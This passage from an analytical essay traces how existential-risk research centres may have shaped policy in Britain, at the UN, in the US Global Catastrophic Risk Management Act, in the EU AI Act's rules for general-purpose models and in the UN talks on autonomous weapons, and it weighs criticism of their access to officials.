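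In Britain, the centers were clearly heard and cited, and the government adopted several of their smaller proposals but not the largest reform they wanted, independent oversight. Rees may also have changed the outcome by getting the House of Lords to study extreme risks at all, since it chooses only a few such inquiries a year.

### The United Nations

The UN had heard from the centers for years before it adopted their vocabulary. Sandberg includes a photograph of Bostrom at the UN in October 2015, and Ord wrote a signed essay on existential risks for the UN's *Human Development Report* in 2020. In 2021 *Our Common Agenda*, a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". It also proposed an emergency platform that would bring governments, companies and UN agencies together to respond to a crisis. The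 platform would start automatically if the crisis was large enough, whatever its cause.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, which still warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but on the platform they only asked the Secretary-General to draft procedures for countries to consider. The pact came with a Declaration on Future Generations, which, according to the Fairness Foundation's *How and why UK politics must embrace long-termism*, calls on leaders to protect future people's rights and interests. Neither document is legally binding.

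Ord's essay shows that he was heard, and the later documents use language that his field made common. But small island states had also long called climate change an existential threat, and the pandemic gave every government a reason to think about global emergencies.

### The United States

The US case went further because Congress passed a law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. According to the Congressional Budget Office's summary of the original plan, an interagency committee would assess the risks, the president would write a strategy based on its advice, and the Department of Homeland Security would run an exercise to test that strategy.

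Congress passed a modified version in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The law makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for coordinating the assessment. It also calls for additions to existing emergency plans, so it created less new bureaucracy than the original bill proposed.

Homeland Security published RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in late October 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The assessment has a section on academic accounts of existential risk, so the field's research had reached an official study.

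The law adopts a general idea that the centers had promoted for years, that governments should compare catastrophic risks, but it is much harder to show that the centers caused the law. An article in Breaking Defense urged Congress to pass the bill for ordinary security reasons, arguing that the military can't defend the country against threats it doesn't understand. Senators who had just lived through a pandemic could find that persuasive without accepting longtermism. The law also requires only an assessment, and doesn't oblige Congress to fund anything the assessment recommends.

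### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its intended use. Hiring software, for example, would face strict rules. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer could avoid most duties, while a small company that built a hiring tool with it would have to meet them. The Future of Life Institute began lobbying that year to make the developers of such models responsible too.

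At first it seemed to be losing. Under a November 2021 draft from the EU's member governments, the rules would not automatically cover general-purpose systems. The French government put these systems back in the draft in May 2022, and the member governments agreed on a common position that included them on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so its popularity cannot explain the change.

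The Future of Life Institute probably helped keep rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the act published a letter responding to the institute's call for a pause on training more powerful AI systems. They found parts of the call alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI.

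Companies and some governments pushed the other way. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* later reported. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany wanted to protect their young AI companies.

The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The institute got its main demand, but companies do much of the testing themselves and can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

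If any of these cases reached the fourth grade, it is probably this one. The Future of Life Institute made a specific demand early, while the official text was moving in the opposite direction, and the demand became law. But in April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a similar demand, supported by more than 50 experts and organizations, including Timnit Gebru, who had just criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Only the officials who rewrote the drafts could say how much each group influenced the change.

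### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

It is much less clear that the Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons changed policy. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, other groups joined it in the Stop Killer Robots coalition in 2013, and countries agreed that November to discuss the subject at the UN. The institute's open letter brought AI researchers into the existing campaign almost two years later, and Russell's film gave diplomats a vivid example, but neither started the talks.

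In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding agreement by 2028. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country could block the negotiations.

Løvold describes how the text weakened during the last night. Supporters first accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a guaranteed treaty. At about 2 a.m. the draft still included an instruction to "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument.

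Accounts of the conference's result differ in emphasis. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, who expects the talks to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, stresses that the conference ended without a mandate for a treaty. Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement".

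Campaigners had already persuaded most governments, but under the consensus rule a single country could block an agreement. Even if each of 128 countries independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that none would object would be about 28%. Supporters could move the talks elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and they could stay out of this one too.

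### Advice or campaigning?

Advice takes few resources to give and can be very specific. "Future Proof" gave officials costed proposals just as they were deciding what to change after the pandemic, but it could not make a minister give up power to an independent body. Campaigners can make it harder for politicians to ignore a subject, though they have less control over what politicians do about it. The Future of Life Institute both advised and campaigned in Brussels. It worked on the wording of the EU's AI Act for more than a year before its pause letter helped put AI in the news.

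Timing seems to have mattered for both methods. The British reforms followed COVID-19, and the European Parliament took up general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release. Centers can prepare workable proposals before such events, though they can't control when the events occur.

### Did a small group get too much access?

Critics object that a few like-minded people have had far too much influence over what governments worry about. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a program that paid for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these advisers would direct attention to speculative disasters instead of present harms, and support rules that suited large AI companies. A similar concern applies to the Lords committee, because a quarter of its members had ties to one small research center.

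Defenders answer that legislators need technical help, that the offices choose and supervise their own advisers, and that few other people were studying these risks. The Lords committee published its members' ties and heard mostly from people outside the centers, and ministers rejected the main structural reform it proposed. Technology companies also have much more money for lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, estimated in 2023 that they were spending at least €113 million a year to influence the EU.

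These replies are good evidence that the centers do not control policy. They are a weaker response to the complaint that officials who want advice on human extinction keep hearing from the same few groups, which often share donors. A legislative committee could address this complaint with little effort by asking witnesses who funds them and by inviting a critic such as Thorstad to examine the probabilities it has been given.
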